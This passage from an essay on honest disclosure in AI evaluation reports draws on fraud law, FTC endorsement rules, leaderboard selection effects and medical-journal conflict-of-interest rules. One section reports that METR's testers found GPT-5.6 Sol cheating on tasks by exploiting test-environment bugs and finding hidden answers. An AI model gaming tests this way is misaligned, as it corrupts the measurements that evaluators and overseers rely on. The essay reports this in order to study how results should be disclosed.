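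The Canadian guidance says little about independence. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent testing. The five key takeaways at the top of the post don't mention conflicts of interest, so someone who read only those would think the guidance was entirely about method.

The post's advice on withholding covers material that an evaluator might want to keep back, such as dangerous datasets, techniques for attacking models, and test questions that could end up in training data. It doesn't discuss cases where a developer wants something removed. It does suggest that the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer could each receive a different level of detail. When a redaction is disputed, evaluators could therefore publish the redacted report and give the full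 one to a government institute, which could confirm that the missing passages were what the evaluator claimed.

| Matter to disclose | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | Charnock and colleagues, on embedded assessments | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Yes, for each test | Scope and access received | Yes, in detail |
| Length of access | Yes, with its likely effect if inadequate | Access received and its limits | Not requested |
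| Developer's rights over the text | In its standing policy | Suggested for detailed reports | Not requested |
| Effect of redactions on conclusions | Yes | Yes | Not requested |
| Ties to the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty in the results | Enough detail to interpret them | Yes | Yes, usually with confidence intervals |

An evaluator could follow the Canadian guidance closely and still leave out the most important facts about its independence. It could describe its tests in full, give every confidence interval, and state that it worked under an agreement with the developer, without disclosing that it had the model for three days or that the developer could have stopped it from publishing.

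## When an omission makes a true report misleading

Suppose an evaluator had a model for three days and writes only "We tested the model before release". This is true, but some readers will assume the testing took weeks. Courts have dealt with omissions like this for well over a century, mostly in disputes over land, shares and bills, and their decisions depend heavily on what the speaker did say.

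An evaluator that reports ten days of access to a model when it had fewer has made a false statement. If it did have ten days of access but the model was offline for seven of them, "We had access for ten days" is a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but misleads because it leaves out a qualifying fact. If the report doesn't mention the length of access at all, that is a pure omission, a silence that doesn't make anything the speaker has said misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, and telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

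### Silence in the common law

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the American Law Institute's summary of US common law on civil wrongs, and courts often follow it. Under section 529, a true statement is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that what it leaves out makes it materially misleading. The commentary gives the example of a prospectus that accurately lists a company's assets, bonds and earnings but doesn't mention its short-term debt.

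Under Section 551, a person who stays silent about a fact is liable only if they had a duty to disclose it to the other party in a business transaction. The duty can arise because the other party trusts them as a client trusts a lawyer, because they have already said something that would mislead without the missing fact, or because they learn that an earlier statement of theirs is no longer true. In some cases they must also correct the other party's mistake about a basic fact, if that party would reasonably expect them to.

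Someone who downloads a free evaluation usually has no transaction with the evaluator, so section 551 would rarely help them. But the section's duty to correct earlier statements is a good model for evaluators. If an evaluator discovers in August that its June tests ran on an older version of the model, the June report has become misleading, even though the evaluator wrote it in good faith.

English law reaches similar results. People making a contract generally have no duty to volunteer information, but a half-truth can be a misrepresentation. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate described farms as let to tenants but left out that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated the description as misleading. In *Notts Patent Brick and Tile v Butler* (1886), a buyer asked whether any covenants restricted the use of the land. The seller's solicitor said he wasn't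 aware of any, which was true because he hadn't read the documents. The court let the buyer out of the purchase. An evaluator that says it is not aware of any conflicts of interest, when it never asked its staff, misleads readers in much the same way.

### Qualifications implied by a billing code

People can also convey a half-truth without writing a sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned Yarushka Rivera, a teenager who received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She reacted badly to a drug the clinic prescribed for bipolar disorder, and later died of a seizure at 17.

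Her mother and stepfather then learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The woman who diagnosed her called herself a psychologist with a PhD, but the degree came from an unaccredited internet college and the state had refused her a licence. The "psychiatrist" who prescribed the drug was a nurse who was not authorised to prescribe unsupervised. The court took these allegations as true because the case had not yet gone to trial.

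The clinic's bills contained codes for services such as individual therapy, and identification numbers that corresponded to particular job titles. The parents sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false or fraudulent claims to the federal government. The clinic's owner argued that a request for payment isn't a statement about anything.

The court unanimously rejected that argument for these bills. By using the codes and numbers, the clinic represented that people in particular jobs had provided particular treatments. Doing so without disclosing that the staff lacked basic qualifications was misleading. The court compared the clinic to a job applicant who lists past jobs and then "retirement", without disclosing that he spent it in prison for bank fraud (summarized by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2016).

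A published evaluation can also imply qualifications without stating them. If an evaluator titles a chapter "Virology assessment" and describes a "laboratory protocol review", readers will assume that someone with laboratory training did the review, even if the evaluator never claimed to have a virologist.

However, the court made it hard to win such cases. An undisclosed breach has to be material to the government's decision to pay, and a minor one isn't. Calling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't automatically make it material. If the government knew about a breach and still paid in full, that is very strong evidence that the breach wasn't material. The court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

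Evaluators could use the same kind of evidence. If a government institute has known for a year who funds an evaluator and still relies on its reports as much as before, the funding probably isn't material to that institute. It may still be material to a journalist or a rival company. Neither knew about the funding, so their behavior doesn't show how they would have reacted to it.

### Opinions and what they rest on

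An evaluator's main conclusion is often an opinion. METR, for example, wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, a prediction nobody could have proved or disproved at the time. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered how opinions can mislead.

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it filed a registration statement containing two sentences that began "We believe". BrokeAndBroker's *BREAKING NEWS Supreme Court Vacates / Remands Omnicare Registration Statement Case* (2015) reproduces both sentences and parts of the judgment. In one, Omnicare said it believed its contracts with drug suppliers and others complied with the law.

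The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. According to SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions*, the company agreed to settlements totaling almost $200 million without admitting or denying guilt. Pension funds that had bought its stock sued.

The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors may reasonably take an opinion to imply something about the speaker's inquiries or knowledge. The opinion is misleading if the speaker leaves out material facts about these that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The law firm Proskauer quotes the court's example of a company that states its belief that it is obeying the law "without having consulted a lawyer". The court sent the case back to decide whether Omnicare had left out such facts.

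Omnicare's investors had to identify particular, material facts about the inquiry the company made or the knowledge it had, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Alleging that the company had no good grounds for its view wasn't enough. An opinion also isn't misleading merely because the speaker knew something that pointed the other way. The court imagined a company whose six senior lawyers approve a practice while one junior lawyer has doubts. The company can leave out the doubts, even if the junior lawyer later turns out to be right.

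An evaluator that writes "We believe the model poses no serious biological risk" without having run any biological tests is like a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Leaving out one grader's doubts about a result that six others accepted would usually be no more misleading than leaving out the junior lawyer's. But if the doubting grader were the only virologist on the team, readers would want to know. The Supreme Court likewise told the lower court to consider the status and expertise of a lawyer whose warning Omnicare had allegedly left out.

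METR avoided this problem by disclosing that it had not based its conclusion about automated research on its own measurement. Without that disclosure, the conclusion would have been just as sincere, but readers would have been wrong about its basis.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result in Omnicare but not with the reasonable-investor test. According to Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court's Long-Awaited Omnicare Decision*, he feared the test might invite "roundabout attacks upon expressions of opinion". Evaluators might share that fear, since a well-funded developer could attack the basis of any opinion it disliked. The decision applies to registration statements for shares, so it doesn't expose ordinary evaluations to that risk.

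### When nothing was said

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

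An investor, Moab Partners, sued Macquarie. US regulations require companies to report known trends likely to affect their income, and Moab argued that Macquarie's failure to do so was enough for a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5(b). That rule prohibits false statements and omissions that make "statements made" misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A claim under the rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, so pure omissions don't qualify, even when a regulation required the company to disclose the missing fact. Moab had argued that investors know about the requirement and therefore read silence as a statement that there is no bad news. The court said this argument would turn every omission into a half-truth.

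Moab had also alleged half-truths. In *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let those claims against Macquarie continue but upheld the dismissal of the pure-omission claims under Rule 10b-5(b). The dispute now depends on what the company said as well as what it left out.

The Supreme Court expressly declined to decide when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, so statements like "We tested the model before release" remain borderline. A developer's lawyer would say that the sentence makes no claim about duration, so not mentioning the three days is a pure omission. A critic would reply that "tested" implies the evaluator had enough time. The critic has the better argument if the evaluator also drew a confident conclusion from the tests.

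Macquarie also shows that a rule against half-truths alone gives evaluators a reason to say less. An evaluator that writes a vague paragraph about its funding can break the rule by misleading readers, while one that writes nothing about funding may comply. Congress filled part of this gap for sellers of shares with a separate law, under which a company can be liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. Evaluators also need a list of required facts, and AEF-1 and the court rules on expert reports provide such lists in different ways.

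An omission can also mislead readers when the evaluator has promised to disclose that information. SecureBio promised a funding disclosure in every public report. If one of its reports didn't mention funding, a reader who knew about the promise might reasonably conclude that there was none. After Macquarie, a US court might not accept that reasoning in a securities case, but readers aren't bound by that legal standard.

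### When advertising rules could reach an evaluator

None of these three cases directly covers an ordinary evaluation report. The False Claims Act could matter to an evaluator that bills the US government for expert work, but most evaluators are more likely to encounter this area of law through a developer's advertising.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Under its 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

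The FTC also distinguishes between half-truths and pure omissions. The tractor maker International Harvester had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out when they opened the tank. In 1984, the FTC held that this omission was unfair but not deceptive. Unfairness is a separate violation with its own test of harm.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies the law to advertisements that use other people's opinions. The guides aren't binding, so the FTC would still have to show that an advertisement broke the underlying law. Three parts of the guides fit AI evaluation well.

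If an advertisement presents an endorser as an expert, the endorser must have the relevant expertise. In one of the FTC's examples, a car advertisement quotes an "engineer". If the person is a chemical engineer, the endorsement is deceptive, even though the job title is true.

An expert must also have used that expertise to examine the product, at least as thoroughly as others in the field would normally think necessary to support the conclusion. An evaluator with three days' access might fail this test if other evaluators would have wanted three weeks.

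Finally, the advertisement must clearly disclose any connection that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect that connection. Examples include payment, personal relationships, free products and early access to a product. In one example from the Guides, a drug company pays a large share of the costs of outside research. The researchers design and run the study themselves, but if the company advertises their findings, it should disclose that it paid. The example would apply almost unchanged to an AI developer that pays for an outside evaluation and advertises the results.

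If a developer ran an advertisement saying "Independent experts found our model safe", the FTC could look at who the experts were, what they tested and who paid them. The developer would be the obvious target, but an endorser can also be liable, for example if it makes claims it knows or should know are deceptive. An evaluator that approves a quotation for an advertisement should check that the quotation keeps its qualifications.

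The FTC probably has no authority over a non-profit's research report. Its powers generally cover businesses that operate for their own or their members' profit, which excludes most charities but not every trade association. Courts also protect scientific argument. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a case under a different statute, a drug company sued over a competitor-funded journal article that it said omitted relevant data. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims, holding that it isn't false advertising for scientists to draw conclusions from honestly described data on a question that other scientists still dispute. The competitor could also distribute extracts, provided they didn't mislead people about the article's conclusions.

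A system card falls in between because it is a technical document that also helps to sell a product. Materiality could also be an obstacle. Someone choosing an AI model to write emails may not care whether it helps with virology, so a misleading claim about biological risk might not affect any purchase. But a bank that wants a model resistant to hackers would care a great deal about a misleading security test.

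### One sentence with four facts missing

A hypothetical evaluator writes, "As independent biosecurity experts, we found no significant uplift." Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The evaluator left out that the developer paid for the work, that no biologist took part, that the model's safeguards were on, and that the report withholds the results of two of the five tests.

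The table classifies each omission, both as the sentence stands and after the evaluator deletes its description of itself.

| Fact left out | Words it qualifies | In the full sentence | In "We found no significant uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer paid | "independent" | Half-truth | Pure omission |
| No biologist took part | "biosecurity experts" | Half-truth, or false if nobody had relevant expertise | Pure omission, but arguably a half-truth about the basis |
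| Safeguards were on | "no significant uplift" | Half-truth | Half-truth |
| Two of five results are withheld | "we found" | Half-truth, or false if either test showed significant uplift | The same |

Many readers take "independent" to mean that the developer didn't pay for the evaluation. An evaluator that uses the word without disclosing such a payment misleads those readers, even if the developer owns no part of it and didn't choose the tests. If the evaluator removes the word, omitting the payment no longer makes anything it said misleading. But the payment is still material, and a standard that requires funding statements would still prohibit the omission.

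People who have spent years on export controls or laboratory security could accurately be called "biosecurity experts". They may know a lot about stopping an attack but very little about whether a protocol would work. Even if a report doesn't use the phrase, readers could argue under Omnicare that it misled them, because they would expect a judgement about biology to come from someone competent in biology.

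If an evaluator reports "no significant uplift" without mentioning that the model's safeguards were on, readers may think the model can't help much. The evaluator learned only that the model didn't help much while its safeguards were working, and that finding will no longer apply if someone finds a way around them. It would be much more accurate to write "no significant uplift from the product as released".

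How much the omission of the withheld tests misleads readers depends on the results. If those tests also showed no uplift, the omission is fairly harmless, although readers will think that only three tests were run. If one of them showed significant uplift, the sentence is a lie, even if the evaluator had a security reason for withholding the details. Perhaps the most likely case is that the results were unclear, which would make the sentence a half-truth because it sounds more certain than the evidence warrants.

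Assuming that the two results were unclear and that the developer wanted them withheld, an honest version would be:

> The developer paid us for this evaluation. We specialise in biosecurity policy, and no biologist took part. We tested the model only with its safeguards on, so we can't say what it could do without them. In three of our five tests, people using the model did no better than people without it. The other two were inconclusive, and we have withheld their results at the developer's request.

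This version sounds less impressive but is more useful, because it shows readers that the next step is to test the model without safeguards and have a biologist check the work. Readers of the original would not know that either is needed.

### The best of 27 variants

Withholding two tests out of five is a small example of selective reporting. A much larger one comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

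*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that the site let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting its tests on a separate ranking for images. Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test variants this way.

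Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose all 27 variants have the same true score. Each measured score will still be a little too high or too low, depending on which visitors happened to vote. Suppose also that these errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation that measures their typical size.

A single variant then has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that all 27 variants score below that line is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%, so there is about a 46% chance that at least one reaches it. The median best score is about 1.95 standard deviations above the true level. This is the value of z at which Φ(z)²⁷ equals one half, where Φ(z) is the chance that one score falls less than z standard deviations above the true level. The average best score is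 slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally much higher. The best of two variants would gain only about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten about 1.5.

Singh and colleagues checked the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked, without telling the site that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other developers' models or variants ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

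Real variants differ in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them is genuine. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer that releases the better one has done nothing wrong, but the model's published score will still tend to include some luck. The site also did not guarantee that the version on its public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't establish how much Meta gained, because the researchers never saw the scores of its private variants. Their simulation results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Cohere's models also compete on the leaderboard, and the researchers began the study because they thought the site was showing a Cohere model too rarely. They disclose this in their introduction, so readers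 can allow for it, and the calculation above doesn't depend on their motives.

A developer that advertises such a score without mentioning the other 26 variants misleads readers, who assume that a score comes from one attempt. Leaderboard organisers also mislead readers if they list the score beside those of models that had one attempt. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. An easier first step would be to print "best of 27" beside the score.

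On tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike ordinary benchmarks, developers would prefer low scores. If an evaluator tests several near-final versions of a model and the developer chooses which result to publish, the published score will tend to understate the danger. The evaluator should therefore report how many versions it tested and who chose among the results. It should do the same for prompts and tools, because reporting only one of twelve set-ups is also selective.

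### Three time horizons for one model

METR tested only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still had to choose among results. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts at cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Its normal scoring rule gives GPT-5.6 a figure of 11.3 hours, and METR could have published that figure alone. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Readers would have seen an unremarkable result without knowing that the model cheated an unusual amount, or that it might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

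Printing only the figure of over 270 hours would have misled readers in the other direction. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, but the figure depends on treating finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the task, and it is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. A developer might have liked to use it in advertising, or a campaigner in a warning.

The middle figure might have been the most misleading one to report alone, because it looks like a sensible compromise but was very uncertain. By discarding the attempts at cheating, METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 95% interval stretched from less than two days' work to more than five years'.

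The two lower figures depend on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as an honest success. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. Reporting only a single number would have hidden these problems too.

Leaving out a doubtful number is usually safer than reporting it without mentioning the doubt. OpenAI's system card gave METR's doubts but none of the figures, so its readers learned less than METR's readers but weren't left with a precise number that METR didn't trust.

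When a reasonable scoring choice changes the answer this much, the evaluator should report the result under each choice. If the results are close, such as 11.3, 11.6 and 11.9 hours, one figure and a note on the method are enough.

### Why honest people tell half-truths

Paltering is misleading others with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiations. In one example, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its owner expects no growth next year. When a buyer asks about next year's sales, the owner replies that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years.

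In one pilot study, more than half of the business executives said they had paltered, or misled someone with true statements, in some of their negotiations. Many people preferred it to lying outright. Those who did it tended to focus on the truth of their words, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. Paltering could win a negotiator a better deal than honesty, but it raised the risk that the talks would fail and that the negotiator's reputation would suffer. People judged it especially harshly when it answered a direct question.

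*Artful Paltering* has five authors, including Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which she denies. The paper was not among the four at issue, but some readers will reasonably give its results a little less weight.

The experiments were also about bargaining, which is different from reporting an evaluation, but an evaluator could easily make the same excuse. A manager might check that every sentence in a draft is true and approve it without considering what a stranger would conclude. A better check is to give the summary to someone outside the project, ask what they believe about the model and the evaluator, and compare their answer with the facts. If they wrongly believe that a biologist did the work, the draft needs changing.

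The finding about direct questions matters for interviews and signed declarations. If a journalist asks "Did the developer pay you?" and the evaluator replies "We have a strict policy on conflicts of interest", the evaluator may have told the truth but has still avoided the question. This is harder to do when the question allows only a yes, a no or a number.

### What a report can leave out

Evaluators may object that no report can include everything. A large evaluation can involve thousands of runs, dozens of small decisions and a team whose members have all had other employers. If every omission could make a report misleading, evaluators would have to publish reports too long to be useful.

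Courts have largely accepted this objection. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Macquarie* that even in fraud cases, companies have no duty to disclose "any and all material information". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the court had called a fact material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It chose this standard partly because companies that feared liability for trivial omissions might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

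An omission makes an evaluation report misleading if the missing fact is likely to change how a reasonable reader weighs the report. If a computer fault destroys one transcript out of 200, the score could change by at most half a percentage point, so the evaluator can leave the loss out of the report or mention it in an appendix. Two missing tests out of five could reverse the conclusion. A grader's summer job at the developer nine years ago probably wouldn't affect a reader's judgment, but OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath answers changed what a high score meant.

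Whether an omission misleads readers depends on the claim as well as the omitted fact. It hardly matters whether the team included a biologist if the evaluator reports only that a model passed 40 of 60 automatically scored coding tasks, but it matters a great deal if the evaluator reports that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon. So it's easier to go through the summary claim by claim, asking which facts would make a reader doubt each one, than to start from a list of everything the evaluator knows.

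Reasonable readers make different assumptions, and evaluators will sometimes misjudge what those are. A biosecurity specialist may assume that safeguards were on unless the report says otherwise, while a minister may not know that safeguards can be switched off. Since a public report has both kinds of reader, the evaluator should write for the one who knows less, which usually takes only a few more words.

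Where the qualification appears also matters. According to BrokeAndBroker's extracts from Omnicare, a reasonable investor reads each statement in light of the surrounding text, including hedges and disclaimers. That expectation is fair for investors who have lawyers and a formal filing, but many people will see only one sentence of an evaluation, quoted in a system card or a news story, and won't see a caveat on page 30.

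The invented biosecurity sentence could include the missing facts and still be one sentence: "In three of five tests that the developer paid for, our team, which included no biologist, found no significant uplift with safeguards on; the other two results are withheld." A developer could still quote only part of it, but the developer, not the evaluator, would then be responsible for the misleading omission.

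## Disclosure rules in scientific and professional publishing

A rule against half-truths doesn't cover an author who never mentions money, so medical journals ask every author the same questions. These are written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Member journals require authors to fill in the ICMJE's disclosure form, and many other journals follow its recommendations voluntarily.

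### The medical journals' form

ICMJE's form has thirteen items. The first covers all support for the work itself since the authors began planning it, with no time limit. Support includes money, study materials, help with writing and payment of the journal's fees. The other twelve go back 36 months:

- grants and contracts, royalties, consulting fees, and payment for lectures or expert testimony
- travel support, patents, and seats on advisory or safety-monitoring boards
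- leadership roles in other organisations, paid or unpaid
- shares and share options
- gifts, equipment, materials and services
- any other financial or non-financial interest.

For each item, authors name the organisations concerned or tick "None", and they can add whether the money went to them or to their employer. They then certify that they answered every question and didn't alter the wording.

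Authors must list ties to anyone whose interests the paper might affect. Someone writing about high blood pressure, for example, lists every maker of blood-pressure drugs they have dealings with, even if the paper never mentions those drugs. By the same principle, someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol would list shares in Anthropic as well as in OpenAI. METR would clearly also list the free model use it receives.

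The form suits evaluators less well on employment and family. It has no separate item for past jobs or talks about future ones, so an author would have to list them under "other". The original form, introduced in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals* (Drazen, Van Der Weyden et al., 2009), asked about the finances of spouses and children under 18, but the current one does not. A version for evaluators should probably restore that question and add an item on jobs, since people so often move between developers and evaluators.

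Authors list these ties, and readers judge whether any of them is a conflict of interest. An earlier version of the form was called a form for "potential conflicts of interest", and *A disclosure form for work submitted to medical journals* (Taichman, Backus et al., 2020) explains why the editors wanted to drop the phrase. Some authors left things out because they disagreed about what was relevant, misunderstood the definitions or forgot. Others feared that listing anything would look like a confession, a worry that often came up over ordinary public grants.

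The drawback of these rules is that they can produce long lists. In one example of good reporting, a cancer drug trial report lists grants to one author from fifteen companies. The trial's sponsor, Merck Sharp and Dohme, appears ninth, under its initials. Readers can find out whether this author had taken other money from the sponsor, but they have to search the list. Evaluators could avoid the problem by putting ties to the developer of the tested model first and the rest in an appendix.

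Readers also need to see the answers. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* recommends publishing them with the article, either as a statement or as the completed form. But *Public health journals’ requirements for authors to disclose funding* examined 163 journals' policies on conflicts of interest and found that only half promised to publish the disclosures in the paper.

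### What the funder did

Because a list of payments does not show what the sponsor was allowed to do, ICMJE wants authors to describe any role the sponsor had in designing the study, handling the data and writing the report, and any restriction on publication. If the sponsor had no role, authors should say so. They should also describe their own access to the data and whether it continues.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, have a separate reporting checklist called CONSORT. The 2025 edition has 30 items. Item 5a covers funding, other support such as free drugs, and the funders' role. Item 5b, new in the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, covers the authors' conflicts of interest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that authors should report whether the funder controlled the final decision on any part of the trial, and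 any measures to limit the funder's influence.

In one sample disclosure statement, the funders had no role in the study. In another, Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. The second arrangement is much more worrying, but both statements disclose the funder's role equally well.

Authors often leave out the funder's role in the research. In a review of 200 trials published in 2015, 178 had a funding statement, but half of the reports didn't describe what the funder did. A separate survey, which asked authors about 200 trials paid for entirely by industry, found that funders had helped to design 173 and analyse the data in 146. So when a report of a fully industry-funded trial doesn't mention the funder's role, readers should probably assume the funder had one.

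ICMJE also advises authors to avoid agreements with sponsors that interfere with their access to all the data or their freedom to analyse it and publish independently. A journal may ask to see the agreement in confidence. METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been hard to reconcile with this advice, since OpenAI had to approve the post. However, METR disclosed those terms, and many trial authors don't disclose theirs.

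In January 2026 the ICMJE added that research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data. It also told authors not to list funders that hadn't contributed to the work, because listing them would be misleading (ICMJE, 2026). Disclosure rules rarely warn against disclosing too much, but this one makes sense. An evaluator that names a government institute as a supporter, in a report the institute didn't help to fund, uses the institute's reputation to make the report seem more credible.

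### When a tie comes to light after publication

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on misconduct. COPE's *Undisclosed conflict of interest in a published article* (2021) is a flowchart that starts when a reader tells the editor about a tie that an author didn't declare. The editor thanks the reader and contacts the author. If the author denies having a conflict, the editor explains the journal's definition, gets a signed statement of all relevant interests, and asks the author's institution for help if necessary.

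If there was a conflict, the editor reassesses the article. If the conflict did not affect the article or its peer review, the journal corrects the author's statement. If it did, the journal retracts the article or corrects both the text and the statement, and considers informing the institution. Finally, the editor tells the reader what happened. The previous version ended with correcting the statement, so an editor following it might never have checked whether the findings were still sound.

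In past cases, the remedy for incomplete disclosure has depended on the facts. One author thought it unnecessary to declare a tie because it had applied only during the research and writing, which is when it could have influenced the work. The journal planned to publish the missing disclosure as a correction. Another author had declared paid consultation for a drug company but gave contradictory answers about the company's part in a literature review. COPE advised retraction if the company had paid the author to write the review.

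An evaluator could follow most of the flowchart and, unlike a journal, could sometimes measure how much a conflict changed the scores. If a grader turns out to have held shares in the developer, someone else can rescore that grader's transcripts and the evaluator can publish both sets of scores. But the evaluator would be investigating its own staff, with no editor to overrule it, so someone from outside should decide whether the conflict affected the findings.

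### José Baselga's undisclosed payments

In 2018 José Baselga was chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and one of two editors-in-chief of the journal *Cancer Discovery*. ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported that he had received nearly $3.5 million from nine companies between August 2013 and the end of 2017. About $3 million was for his stake in a cancer research company that Roche had bought. Yet he had declared no industry ties in about 60% of the nearly 180 papers he had published since 2013, including 87% of those published in 2017.

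The journals had asked for disclosures. In 2015 Baselga stated that he had "nothing to disclose" in a paper on a trial of a Roche drug, while fourteen of his co-authors reported ties to Roche. Baselga called his lapses unintentional. He also argued that 62 of the papers needed no declaration because they described laboratory or other early-stage work. ICMJE's new form would no longer leave that sort of judgement to authors. The reporters answered that early research can matter financially too, because companies use it to decide which products to pursue.

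Baselga resigned from the hospital within a week of the report. He also left the boards of two companies and his post at *Cancer Discovery*, and corrected his disclosures in several journals. The formal penalties were much milder. The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes *Cancer Discovery*, warned authors on its forms that they could face a three-year ban for undisclosed ties, but it had never imposed one. Its panel found his omissions inadvertent, according to the statement Onco'Zine carried, and let him go on publishing. Thomas and Ornstein (2020) later reported in *Memorial Sloan Kettering Gave Top Doctor $1.5M* that the hospital had given him a $1.5 million severance package.

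The hospital said that Baselga had properly told it about his outside work, so it knew about ties that many of his readers didn't.

### Declarations and payment records

The reporters could check Baselga's statements because US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in the Open Payments database. Researchers have used it to check many other authors' disclosures.

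*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who wrote studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. In the three years that counted for disclosure, 149 of them had received more than $100. Of those 149, 28 declared a conflict, 101 declared none, and 20 made no statement. Altogether, 182 doctors declared no conflict, and 55% of them had received payments.

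The largest group of paid authors, 54 of the 149, had received between $100 and $1,000 and declared nothing. An author might honestly not think of a few hundred dollars, which could be a couple of dinners, as a conflict. But ICMJE's form has no minimum amount, so authors don't need to decide whether a payment is large enough to declare.

Results like these depend heavily on the denominator. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* checked 683 authors of presentations to a society of surgeons in 2023 and 2024. It found that 82 had a significant tie they hadn't disclosed, which is 12% of everyone checked but about half of the 165 who had a significant tie to disclose. Hopewell and colleagues cite a similar figure for industry-funded trials, where 50% of authors had undisclosed conflicts, against 30% in other trials.

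Journals do little to prevent this. None of the 163 public health journals' policies described a procedure for verifying what authors declared. The editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine* told ProPublica that her journal didn't routinely check because it lacked the resources. ICMJE doesn't monitor how journals apply its rules either (Teixeira da Silva and Daly, 2023, *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful of the New ICMJE Disclosure Form*).

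Nobody could run the same study on AI evaluators, because AI developers don't have to report what they pay them. The lack of similar findings about evaluators is therefore not evidence that they are more honest. A developer could fix part of this problem by publishing a list of the payments and free model use it gives evaluators, which readers could compare with the evaluators' statements.

### AI conferences, preprints and blog posts

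AI research has lighter disclosure rules than medicine. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has required authors to declare funding and competing interests in the acknowledgements. Because review is anonymous, authors leave the acknowledgements out of the version that reviewers see. Readers eventually see the declaration, but reviewers assess the methods without knowing who funded the work. In medicine, an editor can consider a conflict of interest before accepting a paper.

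The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computing journals and conferences, expects authors to acknowledge financial support. But its conflict-of-interest policy is mainly meant to keep reviewers and editors away from papers by their own colleagues and collaborators.

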